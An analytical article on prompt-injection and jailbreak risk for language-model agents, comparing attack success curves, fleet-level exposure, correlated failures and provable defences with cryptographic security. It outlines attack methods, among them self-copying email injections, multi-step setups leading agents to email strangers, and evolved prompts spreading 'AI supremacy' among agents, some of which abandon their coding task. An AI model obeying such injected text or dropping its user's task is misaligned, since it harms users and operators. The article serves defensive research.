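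Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the idea to language models. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate, and $I$ the number of bits of information about success that each response reveals. With almost no information, they estimate that the attacker needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries. With some, the number is about

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

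For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and half a bit per response, the attacker needs 13 queries where blind guessing takes about 100. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the figures are 20 and 1,000. The paper's theorems establish the logarithmic formula, while $1/\varepsilon$ is a looser comparison. (The abstract calls it "quadratic", which doesn't match the text.)

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to jailbreak seven models, extract their hidden instructions and recover text the models had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. The gain depended on using the information, and attackers who reworded their request without looking at the previous response did not follow the formula.

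In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li (ICML 2026), a language model attacked an agent over 15 rounds. The attacker read each reply and could change its approach, while the agent treated every round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time counting only the first round, and 8.3–19.0% of the time counting all 15.

That rise alone doesn't prove that feedback helped, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The difficulty of the 21 scenarios also varied widely from model to model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but in one scenario attackers beat it 60% of the time and the other two models only 7% of the time.

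Stronger evidence comes from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on at most 27% of tasks. Attackers who revised the injection after each failure succeeded on 65%. Against Kimi K2, revision raised the success rate from 0.59% to 95%, while repetition could have raised it to at most 31%.

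For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a maximum success rate of 73%, but revised attacks reached only 31%. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and revising the attacks didn't make up for the difference. Attackers succeeded far more often at making Sonnet 5 give a false answer (41%) than at making it change something in an application (8%).

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a larger attack, in which 16 copies of a model worked on each of 100 scenarios and shared notes and their best attempts. Each attack aimed for a harmless action that the user had not asked for, and the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within the full 320.

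The attack success rate rose faster than independent attempts would allow. If 87% of scenarios survive 150 attempts, at least $0.87^{320/150}$, or 74%, should survive 320, and more if some scenarios are harder to attack than others. In the test, only 66% did. Chance may account for part of the gap because there were only 100 scenarios, but the result suggests that the later attempts were better than the earlier ones.

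The attackers could also apply lessons from one scenario to later ones. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon started with no list of known tricks and failed to break 35% of scenarios in 150 attempts. When it could record each successful trick and reuse it in later scenarios, only 5% remained unbroken.

Showing the attacker the target's reasoning had a smaller effect here than in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, seeing the reasoning reduced the share of unbroken scenarios from 73% to 61% when the target was another copy of the same model, and from 100% to 92% when it was Argon. The two studies use different measures, since one counts queries and the other counts successes within a fixed number of queries.

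### The same curves for a 128-bit key

Each guess at a 128-bit key also raises the chance of success, by $2^{-128}$. The table compares this with two of the earlier curves.

| Target | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target with $p = 1\%$ | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N | 0.6% (plain request) | 41% | 78% |
| A 128-bit key | $3 \times 10^{-39}$ | $3 \times 10^{-37}$ | $3 \times 10^{-35}$ |

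An attacker guessing a key stays on the first, nearly straight part of the exponential curve. Randomly generated keys are all equally hard to guess, so the attacker can't start with the easy ones and no power law arises. The designer knows in advance the chance of success after any number of guesses, and so doesn't need to extrapolate from a small test.

Feedback barely helps an attacker who is guessing a cipher's key. A wrong guess rules out only one key, so a single guess provides about $4 \times 10^{-37}$ bits of information on average. By contrast, each response in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments could reveal a substantial fraction of a bit. The key guesser also has no equivalent of the added string that makes every request easier, unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher or its software.

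### What rate limits and bans change

A limit on attempts reduces $k$ but does not change $p$. How much this helps depends on how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Allowing 100 attempts instead of 10,000 would have cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 78% to 41%. Even a limit of three attempts would make little difference in Opus 5's weak browsing scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeed. Limits work better against attackers who need time to learn. Stopping Google's swarm at 150 attempts instead of 320 would have prevented more than half of its successes against Argon.

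Hiding the model's reasoning and word probabilities can make a query limit more effective. If an attacker needs a few dozen queries with this information and a thousand without it, a limit of 100 stops the attack only when the information is hidden. Training can also help. A defence in *SecPO* (2026) raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 109 to 227.

A ban is more powerful than a delay because it can end the series. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $q$. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

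$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $q = 10\%$, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62%, even if the attacker learns nothing along the way. An attacker who keeps notes does better still, because they can use what they learned from banned accounts.

A strict limit on attempts is enough for bank cards. A thief with three guesses at a randomly assigned four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance of success, which the bank can calculate because it knows there are 10,000 equally likely codes. A model's developer, however, has to estimate $p$, which differs between requests and rises as attackers improve.

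Limits on the victim's account do little against a prompt injection that the attacker has already refined elsewhere. A developer can restrict practice attacks on its own service, but not on a model whose weights are public. An attacker can develop injections on such a model without risking a ban, then try the best ones on the real target.

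## How does risk add up over many agent actions?

An agent that works all day meets text from strangers even if nobody is targeting its user. It may read hundreds of web pages, emails and files, and a few of them may contain an injection that someone planted for whichever agent came along. The operator's risk depends on the number of exposures, meaning occasions on which the agent processes content that an attacker could have written, on the share of those exposures that are hostile, and on how often a hostile exposure succeeds. With $N$ exposures, a hostile share $h$ and a success rate $p$ per hostile exposure, the expected number of successful attacks is

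$$N \times h \times p.$$

This formula needs no assumption about independence, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Published attack success rates supply only $p$. For its browsing test, Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the attack, so the 2.09% rate for Claude Opus 5 in September is a rate per hostile page. The rate per page of ordinary browsing would be far lower. Attackers control the hostile share, $h$, and will plant more injections if doing so is profitable, so an operator who measures $h$ this month can't rely on that figure next year.

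### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An operator may also want to know the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If hostile exposure $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; \Pr[\text{at least one success}] \;\le\; \sum_i p_i.$$

The lower bound holds because a success on the most dangerous exposure already counts as at least one success. The upper bound holds because adding the separate probabilities counts every outcome that includes a success, and counts those with several successes more than once. Here are the bounds when every $p_i$ is 0.1%.

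| Hostile exposures | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 100% |

At a 0.1% success rate, the expected number of successes in 3,000 hostile exposures is three, whether or not the exposures are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the operator has a 99.9% chance of no loss and a 0.1% chance of 3,000 losses. If they are independent, at least one loss is very likely, but more than ten would be very unlikely.

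For small numbers of exposures, the risk calculated by assuming independence is close to the upper bound. The assumption therefore gives a cautious estimate of the chance that something goes wrong, but it can badly underestimate how much could go wrong at once.

Now suppose that each hostile exposure succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$. The upper bound for 3,000 exposures is

$$3{,}000 \times 2^{-128} \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-36}.$$

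A cryptographer needs no further analysis, because the risk cannot exceed this figure however the failures depend on each other. For the same reason, a negligible probability stays negligible over any polynomial number of tries. At a 0.1% attack success rate per exposure, the upper bound reaches 100% after 1,000 hostile exposures. From that point it no longer limits the risk, so the operator has to find out how the failures are related.

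### Ten thousand agents reading the web

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each agent reads 500 pages a day, and one page in 1,000 is hostile. The fleet reads five million pages a day, 5,000 of them hostile. At a success rate of 0.1%, the company should expect five successful attacks a day, or about 1,800 a year.

A single user faces a much smaller risk than the fleet. One agent encounters a hostile page every two days on average, so it would take more than 16 years to encounter 3,000 of them, while the fleet encounters that many in about 14 hours. If the attacks are independent, about one user in six will suffer at least one successful attack in a year.

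The hostile share in this example is invented, but the success rate is realistic for a good model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Opus 5. The 0.4% rate would mean 20 successes a day. If only one page in 100,000 were hostile, a 0.1% rate would produce one success every 20 days. With a success rate of $2^{-128}$ and the original hostile share, the first success would take about $2 \times 10^{32}$ years on average.

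### When copies of a model fail together

Users of an agent usually share one model, so an injection that works on one copy is likely to work on many others, and losses tend to occur together. With a cipher, each user has a different key, so an attacker who recovers one learns nothing about the others.

Anthropic writes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it", but its own browsing results suggest a less extreme pattern. In September, Opus 5 faced ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. All of the roughly 23 successes came from seven scenarios, and even in those, only about a third of attempts worked. Copies of a model don't behave identically, because their answers are partly random and their users have different tasks.

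Even so, the effect on the fleet can be large. Suppose attackers write a new injection each day, and all 5,000 hostile pages that day carry it. The table below compares three ways the successes could be related, each averaging five successes a day. The middle row uses the correlation of 0.07 estimated earlier from Anthropic's desktop test and assumes success probabilities follow a Beta distribution.

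| Relation between successes | Days with any success | Average number on such a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.3% | 5 |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 7.6% | about 66 |
| All succeed or all fail | 0.1% | 5,000 |

In the middle case, the company has nearly two quiet weeks for each bad day. A month without incidents would be weak evidence that its agents were safe. In the last case it would usually see nothing for years, and then lose control of half the fleet in a day. (The number is half because 10,000 agents meet only 5,000 hostile pages.)

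Shared failure gives defenders one advantage they would not have against independent attacks, because they can block an injection everywhere after recognising it once. If 5,000 copies of an injection arrive evenly over a day and a third of them work, attackers succeed about 70 times an hour. A company that finds and blocks the injection within an hour suffers about 70 losses, while one that takes a day suffers about 1,700.

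### When one success controls the later steps

An attack that needs many steps is not necessarily hard to complete, because an agent that has accepted a false premise at the first step may treat the later ones as part of its job. Suppose an attack has three steps and the agent takes the first 50% of the time. If it takes each of the other two with the same chance, independently of the others, the attacker completes all three 12.5% of the time. If it always continues after the first step, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time.

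*AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for multi-step attacks on agents, uses this effect. An agent asked to add an event to a calendar would probably reject a sudden instruction to email a stranger. AgentLAB's attack therefore adds an intermediate action, such as searching the user's email, that gives the agent an apparent reason to send the message. One language model plans the sequence of actions, and another writes the surrounding story and places pieces of it in content the agent will read along the way.

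An attack spread over several steps is hard to catch with a filter that checks each tool result separately, because no single piece needs to look malicious. *ROPE* (2026) reports that AgentLAB found defences built for one-step injections did not reliably stop such attacks. *ROPE* tests its own defence on AgentLAB's attacks across an inbox, a calendar and files. The defence checks where the values in an agent's actions came from, and no attack got past it on any of three models. An attacker's bank account number, for example, has the same origin however many steps the attack takes.

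*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes a more demanding way to build long attacks. The experimenters first recorded 320 normal runs each of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering eight scenarios, four skills and ten variants of each task. The program that writes the injections can use a recording to fit the attack to what the agent would have done anyway. The experimenters used 42 combinations of attack goal and hiding place, and included harms that remain after the session ends.

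The researchers kept an attack only if it led to at least two causally connected harmful steps and the agent still at least partly finished the user's task. The second condition matters for counting losses because a user who receives the requested work has little reason to investigate. The attacker's access to a recording is realistic for a public product, but much less so for a company's private workflow.

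*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports attack success rates for long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor added injections based on real attacks to tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Attackers succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% against both Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margin of error for the two Claude models is 4.2 percentage points.

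The Opus 5 figure is much higher than the model's 0.4% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the two tests used different attacks as well as different tasks. To measure the effect of task length alone, testers would have to run the same attacks in short and long versions of one task.

### Memory and spread between agents

Many agents keep notes for later sessions. An injection that gets into those notes can keep influencing the agent after it has closed the hostile page, in which case the expected number of successful attacks understates the damage. For example, if attacks succeed against five agents a day and stay in memory for 30 days, about 150 agents are under an attacker's influence at any time, compared with only a few if each agent recovers at the end of its session.

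An agent can also pass the attack to other agents. Suppose that messages from each compromised agent reach $c$ others, and that the injection works on each of those with probability $s$. Each compromised agent then compromises $R = cs$ more on average. While $R$ is below 1, an outbreak from one agent dies out after reaching about

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

agents in total, including the first. At $R = 0.5$ the total is two, and at $R = 0.9$ it is ten. Above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs out of new agents or somebody stops it.

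The average success rate over all injections can understate the risk of spread, because an injection that is already spreading has worked on this model at least once. With 20 contacts and the average rate of 0.1%, $R$ is only 0.02, and spread hardly matters. If the injection resembles the attacks in Opus 5's seven weak browsing scenarios, $s$ is about a third and $R$ is nearly 7. The true value would probably be lower than 7, because the recipients have other tasks and the injection must also make each agent pass it on.

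CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found injections that meet the second requirement in June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI had also given GPT-Red the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email about a training session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end so that a scheduling system can index it. The agent complies, so its reply carries the hidden instructions to the next reader. In another example, a false system warning in a dataset leads the agent to delete the user's report and copy the attack into a file.

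GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, was both attacker and victim in these two cases. In a third, an attack led GPT-5.5 through a chain of Slack messages and got it to forward the injection. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The examples prove that self-copying injections exist, but they don't provide a value for $R$. OpenAI now trains its models against them. Commentators whom Cross cites also advise companies to limit which agents can write to shared places, which would reduce $c$ even if the training failed.

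*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how ideas spread in a small team of agents. Six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each, with shared files and private messages. One agent had a system prompt that made it promote an idea, and it could contact the others only by message. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Another model had rewritten the prompts over many generations, keeping those that spread best.

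Each agent kept a memory file and was warned at the end that everything else was about to be wiped. The experimenters counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly argued for the idea. This test is strict, and it detects infections that would last into another session.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but did not take hold among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily, and one group of Haiku agents left their coding task to start a project on recording whales. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which had to convince the rest. The prompts, which had evolved in a fully connected team, often failed at the second step.

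Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions protected the agents almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Their experiment starts with an agent whose instructions the attacker already controls, so it doesn't measure how hard the first break-in is. The warning may also fail against adaptive attackers, as other defences did, because an attacker could evolve messages specifically to overcome it.

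### Do safeguard layers multiply?

Companies try to reduce $p$ by adding safeguards around the model. As with separately written versions of a program, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Here that means a filter has to be as good at catching the injections that fool the model as the ones that don't. In general, if two layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, the share that both miss satisfies

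$$\max(0,\; m_1+m_2-1) \;\le\; m_{\text{both}} \;\le\; \min(m_1, m_2).$$

With two rates of 10%, multiplying gives 1%, but the true combined rate can be anything from zero to 10%.

Anthropic's September coding results allow a rough test because they give attack success rates with and without probes for both versions of the Shade attacker. The table covers models with thinking on. "Share left" is the rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

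| Model | Older attacker, without → with probes | Share left | Newer attacker, without → with probes | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 15% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 22% | 56.87% → 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 25% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 30% | 19.47% → 15.76% | 81% |

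For Opus 5, the probes seem to cut the attack success rate by a fairly stable factor, about seven against the older attacker and five against the newer one. On their own, these two results might reasonably suggest that the model and the probes fail independently.

The results for the other models make that hard to believe. If the probes were equally likely to miss an injection whether or not it would fool the model, the share left would be about the same for every model facing the same attacks. Against the newer attacker, that share ranges from 20% for Opus 5 to 81% for Sonnet 5. With thinking off, it is 93% for Sonnet 5, so the probes stopped very little.

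A likely explanation is that some injections are better disguised than others. Sonnet 5 resisted most of the newer attacker's attempts, and those that fooled it may have been the subtle ones, which are also the hardest for a probe to recognise. The comparison is imperfect because Shade's attempts and the probes may differ between models, and because the older Opus 4.8 handled many of the requests sent to Opus 5 and the Fable models. Even so, applying Opus 5's fivefold reduction to Sonnet 5 would have predicted a rate of 3.9% with probes, but the actual rate was 15.76%.

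The probes also reduced the success rate of individual attempts more than the share of scenarios that attackers eventually broke. Against the newer attacker, Opus 5 with probes still failed at least once in all 40 scenarios. In an average scenario, an attacker would need five or six tries instead of one, which is a small obstacle for someone who can practise in private. VentureBeat reports that attackers also broke most scenarios against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts on a graphical desktop, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

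How much a layer helps also depends on the setting. In the September desktop test, probes cut Sonnet 5's rate from 4.86% to 1.04% with thinking off, a far better result than in coding. For Opus 5, they left the rate at 0.18% with thinking on and lowered it only from 3.57% to 3.29% with thinking off.

Anthropic's explicit claim of independence concerns the two layers of auto mode, the probes and the tool-call classifier. The July card says that one layer checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". The September card replaces that phrase with the statement that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". The later wording may mean only that an attack has to get past both layers, which is correct but doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

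In Anthropic's July browsing tests, attackers succeeded in about 406 of 1,290 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and in only one with auto mode on. Against Claude Mythos 5, auto mode reduced successes from about 383 to none. The two layers together stopped nearly all the attacks, but Anthropic's testers had not tailored those attacks to the layers. Anthropic gives no browsing rates for either layer alone, so we can't tell from these results whether the layers fail independently.

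A single accident is less likely to disable both layers if they check different things, but an attacker can look for one method that gets past both. Rehberger's attack gave the probes no injected instruction to recognise and the classifier only harmless-looking steps to judge. It worked in ten of 15 attempts. If each layer had independently missed 10% of attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have been about 14%. To find the combined failure rate, an operator has to test the layers together against an attacker who can practise on both.

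## Can a model or agent be given a guarantee against every attacker?

An operator who cannot test an agent against every attacker can try to prove a guarantee that holds for every attack, as cryptographers do. Researchers have proved such guarantees for small changes to an input and for the actions that an agent may take. They have also proved that some popular defences, such as a filter much weaker than the model it protects, cannot stop every attack.

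### Adding noise to an image

The first such guarantees for large neural networks were for image classifiers, where most earlier defences against small pixel changes had failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for a method that two earlier groups had proposed with weaker proofs.

The method makes many copies of the picture and adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the picture smaller than

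$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof works because moving the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a label that covers nearly all of the old cloud must still cover much of the new one. With two labels, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 90\%$, a change of size 0.5 can cut the top label's share to 61% at worst. The label can lose its majority only when the change reaches 0.64, which is $R$.

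Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, $p_A$ is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$. The defender draws the noise, so this sample comes from exactly the distribution that defines $p_A$, unlike the attacks in a jailbreak test. The theorem covers every change smaller than $R$, including those nobody has tried, and it assumes nothing about the classifier.

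The noise level $\sigma$ can be raised, like a cipher's security parameter, but doing so makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. At radius 1, an attacker can change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by eight. Raising $\sigma$ from the best setting for radius 0.5 to the best for radius 3 also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

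### Adding noise to a prompt

Some automated jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of those characters could cut the attack's success rate below 1%. The paper's defence copies the prompt $N$ times, randomly changes some characters in each copy and sends all the copies to the model. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

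The guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that the attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the added string change. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a random copy changes that many, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t},$$

which is the chance that at least half the copies defuse the attack. Cohen's theorem needs no assumption about the attack except its size. This one covers only attacks that break when $k$ characters change, and an attacker is free to look for one that doesn't.

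In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the success rate fell exponentially but did not reach zero. For one attack and one type of random change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which never drops below 1.3%. Their new certificate therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters change. (They call the older assumption "overly conservative", although assuming that attacks always fail favours the defender.)

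In the worked example, $k = 6$, $\varepsilon = 5\%$, and the prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack. Each copy changes 24 characters. At least six of these belong to the attack about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$. With ten copies, the formula gives the attacker at most a 0.002% chance of success.

That figure is probably far too low. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from an average over many attacks, but the formula needs it to hold for each attack. A few strings that still work after every change could account for the whole 5%, and the vote would not stop such a string however many copies the defender makes. The flat end of the fitted curve suggests that some strings like this exist. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted curves may not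 apply to other attacks or models.

### Why a limit on edits does not cover rewording

A small change to a picture's pixels doesn't change its meaning, so a guarantee that covers small changes is useful. In text, the number of edited characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "Do not send the file" and "Do now send the file" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. "Summarise my inbox" and "Give me a short overview of today's mail" mean nearly the same thing, but turning one into the other takes many edits. A guarantee that covers only small edits therefore stops applying once an attacker rewords the prompt.

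The attacker also has no original prompt to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers usually let someone attacking a language model enter any text, and that nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. They see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" without a limit on the attacker's input and a formal definition of harm.

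Kumarappan and Mehrotra's results fit this. They also tested PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, and expect it to need a larger $k$ than the odd strings do. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that preserve meaning. Across three models and three attacks, this gave the best balance of robustness and usefulness among the defences compared. A guarantee like Cohen's for this defence would also need a measure of distance between meanings, and a proof that prompts close together by that measure produce similar sets of rewrites.

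### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often screen prompts with a separate filter because it is cheaper than retraining the model. They usually make the filter much smaller than the model to keep costs and delays down. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail.

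The argument uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines cannot speed up. Suppose that a filter has one second to examine a prompt and the model has 100 seconds to answer it. If a harmful request takes 50 seconds to unlock, only the model has time to read it. The attacker also disguises the locked request as an ordinary prompt, so the filter cannot block it by rejecting everything unreadable. A program that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the disguised prompts from ordinary ones, so a filter that accepts ordinary prompts must accept the disguised ones about as often.

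This is the kind of reduction cryptographers use for ciphers, because anyone who built such a filter could also break the puzzle. But here the guarantee favors the attacker, and it holds against every fast filter.

The theorem also depends on unproved assumptions. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The original time-lock puzzle, from 1996, requires squaring a number repeatedly, and it is secure only if there is no shortcut for someone who cannot factor a large number. More recent puzzles use lattice problems. The 2025 preprint also has versions of the theorem that need no time-lock puzzles and apply to any polynomial-time filter, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example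 by sharing a secret key.

The theorem shows that weak filters fail for at least one model. That model solves the puzzle and obeys the request hidden inside, behaviour that Ball and colleagues concede may be "contrived". They argue that an outside filter has to work with any model, so a single counterexample rules out a universal filter. They also cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked artificial until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. But a developer needs a filter for one particular model, which may be unable to solve the puzzle or may refuse the request inside. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

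The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power between the model and the filter. In the usual definition, a model that runs for $t$ steps faces a filter that runs for at most $t^c$ steps, with $c$ below 1. If $c = \tfrac12$ and the model runs for a million steps, the filter can run for only a thousand. The theorem may not cover a filter that does a tenth of the model's work, and it does not cover one as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that companies should use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, and should let auditors see a model's weights.

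They prove a similar result for filters on the model's answers, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The result concerns harm that only a much longer computation, or events in the world, would reveal. A business plan with a concealed bad effect might fit that description, but an agent's attempt to email a forbidden address does not, because a simple program can recognise it.

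Their experiments show that many jailbreaks get past current filters without any such puzzle. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the prompts were encoded in simple ways, Llama Guard 2 missed between 66% and 88%. These are ordinary attack rates for two small filters, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

### Behaviours with a small but non-zero probability

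A developer could instead train the model itself so that bad behaviour becomes extremely rare. According to Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, rare is not enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

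A prompt $s$ changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose the attacker fills the prompt with sentences that the bad component would write. If each sentence raises the logarithm of these odds by $\beta$ on average, about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences make the two components equally likely, and further sentences make the bad one dominate.

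With $\beta = 1$, a value chosen only for illustration, the attacker needs about 14 sentences if the bad component has a weight of one in a million. If the developer cuts the weight to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 28, and even a weight of $2^{-128}$ would take 89. Halving $\alpha$ adds less than one sentence to the attack rather than doubling the attacker's work, as halving the chance of guessing a cipher's key would.

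Wolf and colleagues prove that a protective instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the prompt needed to make a model misbehave but doesn't rule out such a prompt. Choosing the best of several answers doesn't rule it out either. They also used the proof's method to write prompts that made LLaMA models misbehave.

The conclusion depends on the mixture assumption, which requires the bad component to stay distinguishable from the good one and to keep behaving badly, however long the text becomes. A model trained to recover after a run of bad sentences might have no such component. Limiting prompt length can also help if the attack needs a longer prompt than the limit allows.

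Neither this theorem nor the one about filters predicts how often attackers will succeed in practice. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think a complex system of imperfect safeguards may be secure enough. That view is consistent with both proofs if the operator can tolerate some failures.

### Separating instructions from data

Even if some text fools a model, its operator can limit what the model is able to do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which uses two language models with different powers.

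Imagine a user who asks an agent to pay the invoice in Anna's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values. It has no tools, so it cannot act on instructions in the text.
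3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "the account number for a payment must come from a trusted source".

An injection in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The attacker could still put a different account number in the invoice. But the number's label shows that it came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment, whatever the email says.

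Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the most common labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. A value computed from several others takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so a total that includes one untrusted number is untrusted, and a summary that draws on one secret document is secret.

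With this check, a guarantee can again cover every attack. If the policy and the interpreter are correct, no text in any email can cause a payment to an account number taken from that email. The puzzle that defeats a weak filter doesn't work here, because the check depends on where the text came from, not what it means. A prompt that brings out a model's worst behaviour doesn't help either, since the check also applies to a misbehaving model.

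A system that trusts the user's request and restricts only tool calls does not protect against jailbreaks, where the harm is usually in the answer itself.

### What the guarantee costs

A genuine invoice carries the same label as a forged one, so the policy blocks both. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect on task completion by rerunning CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with 16 such tasks and nine attacks on each. With no attack and the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% using either model.

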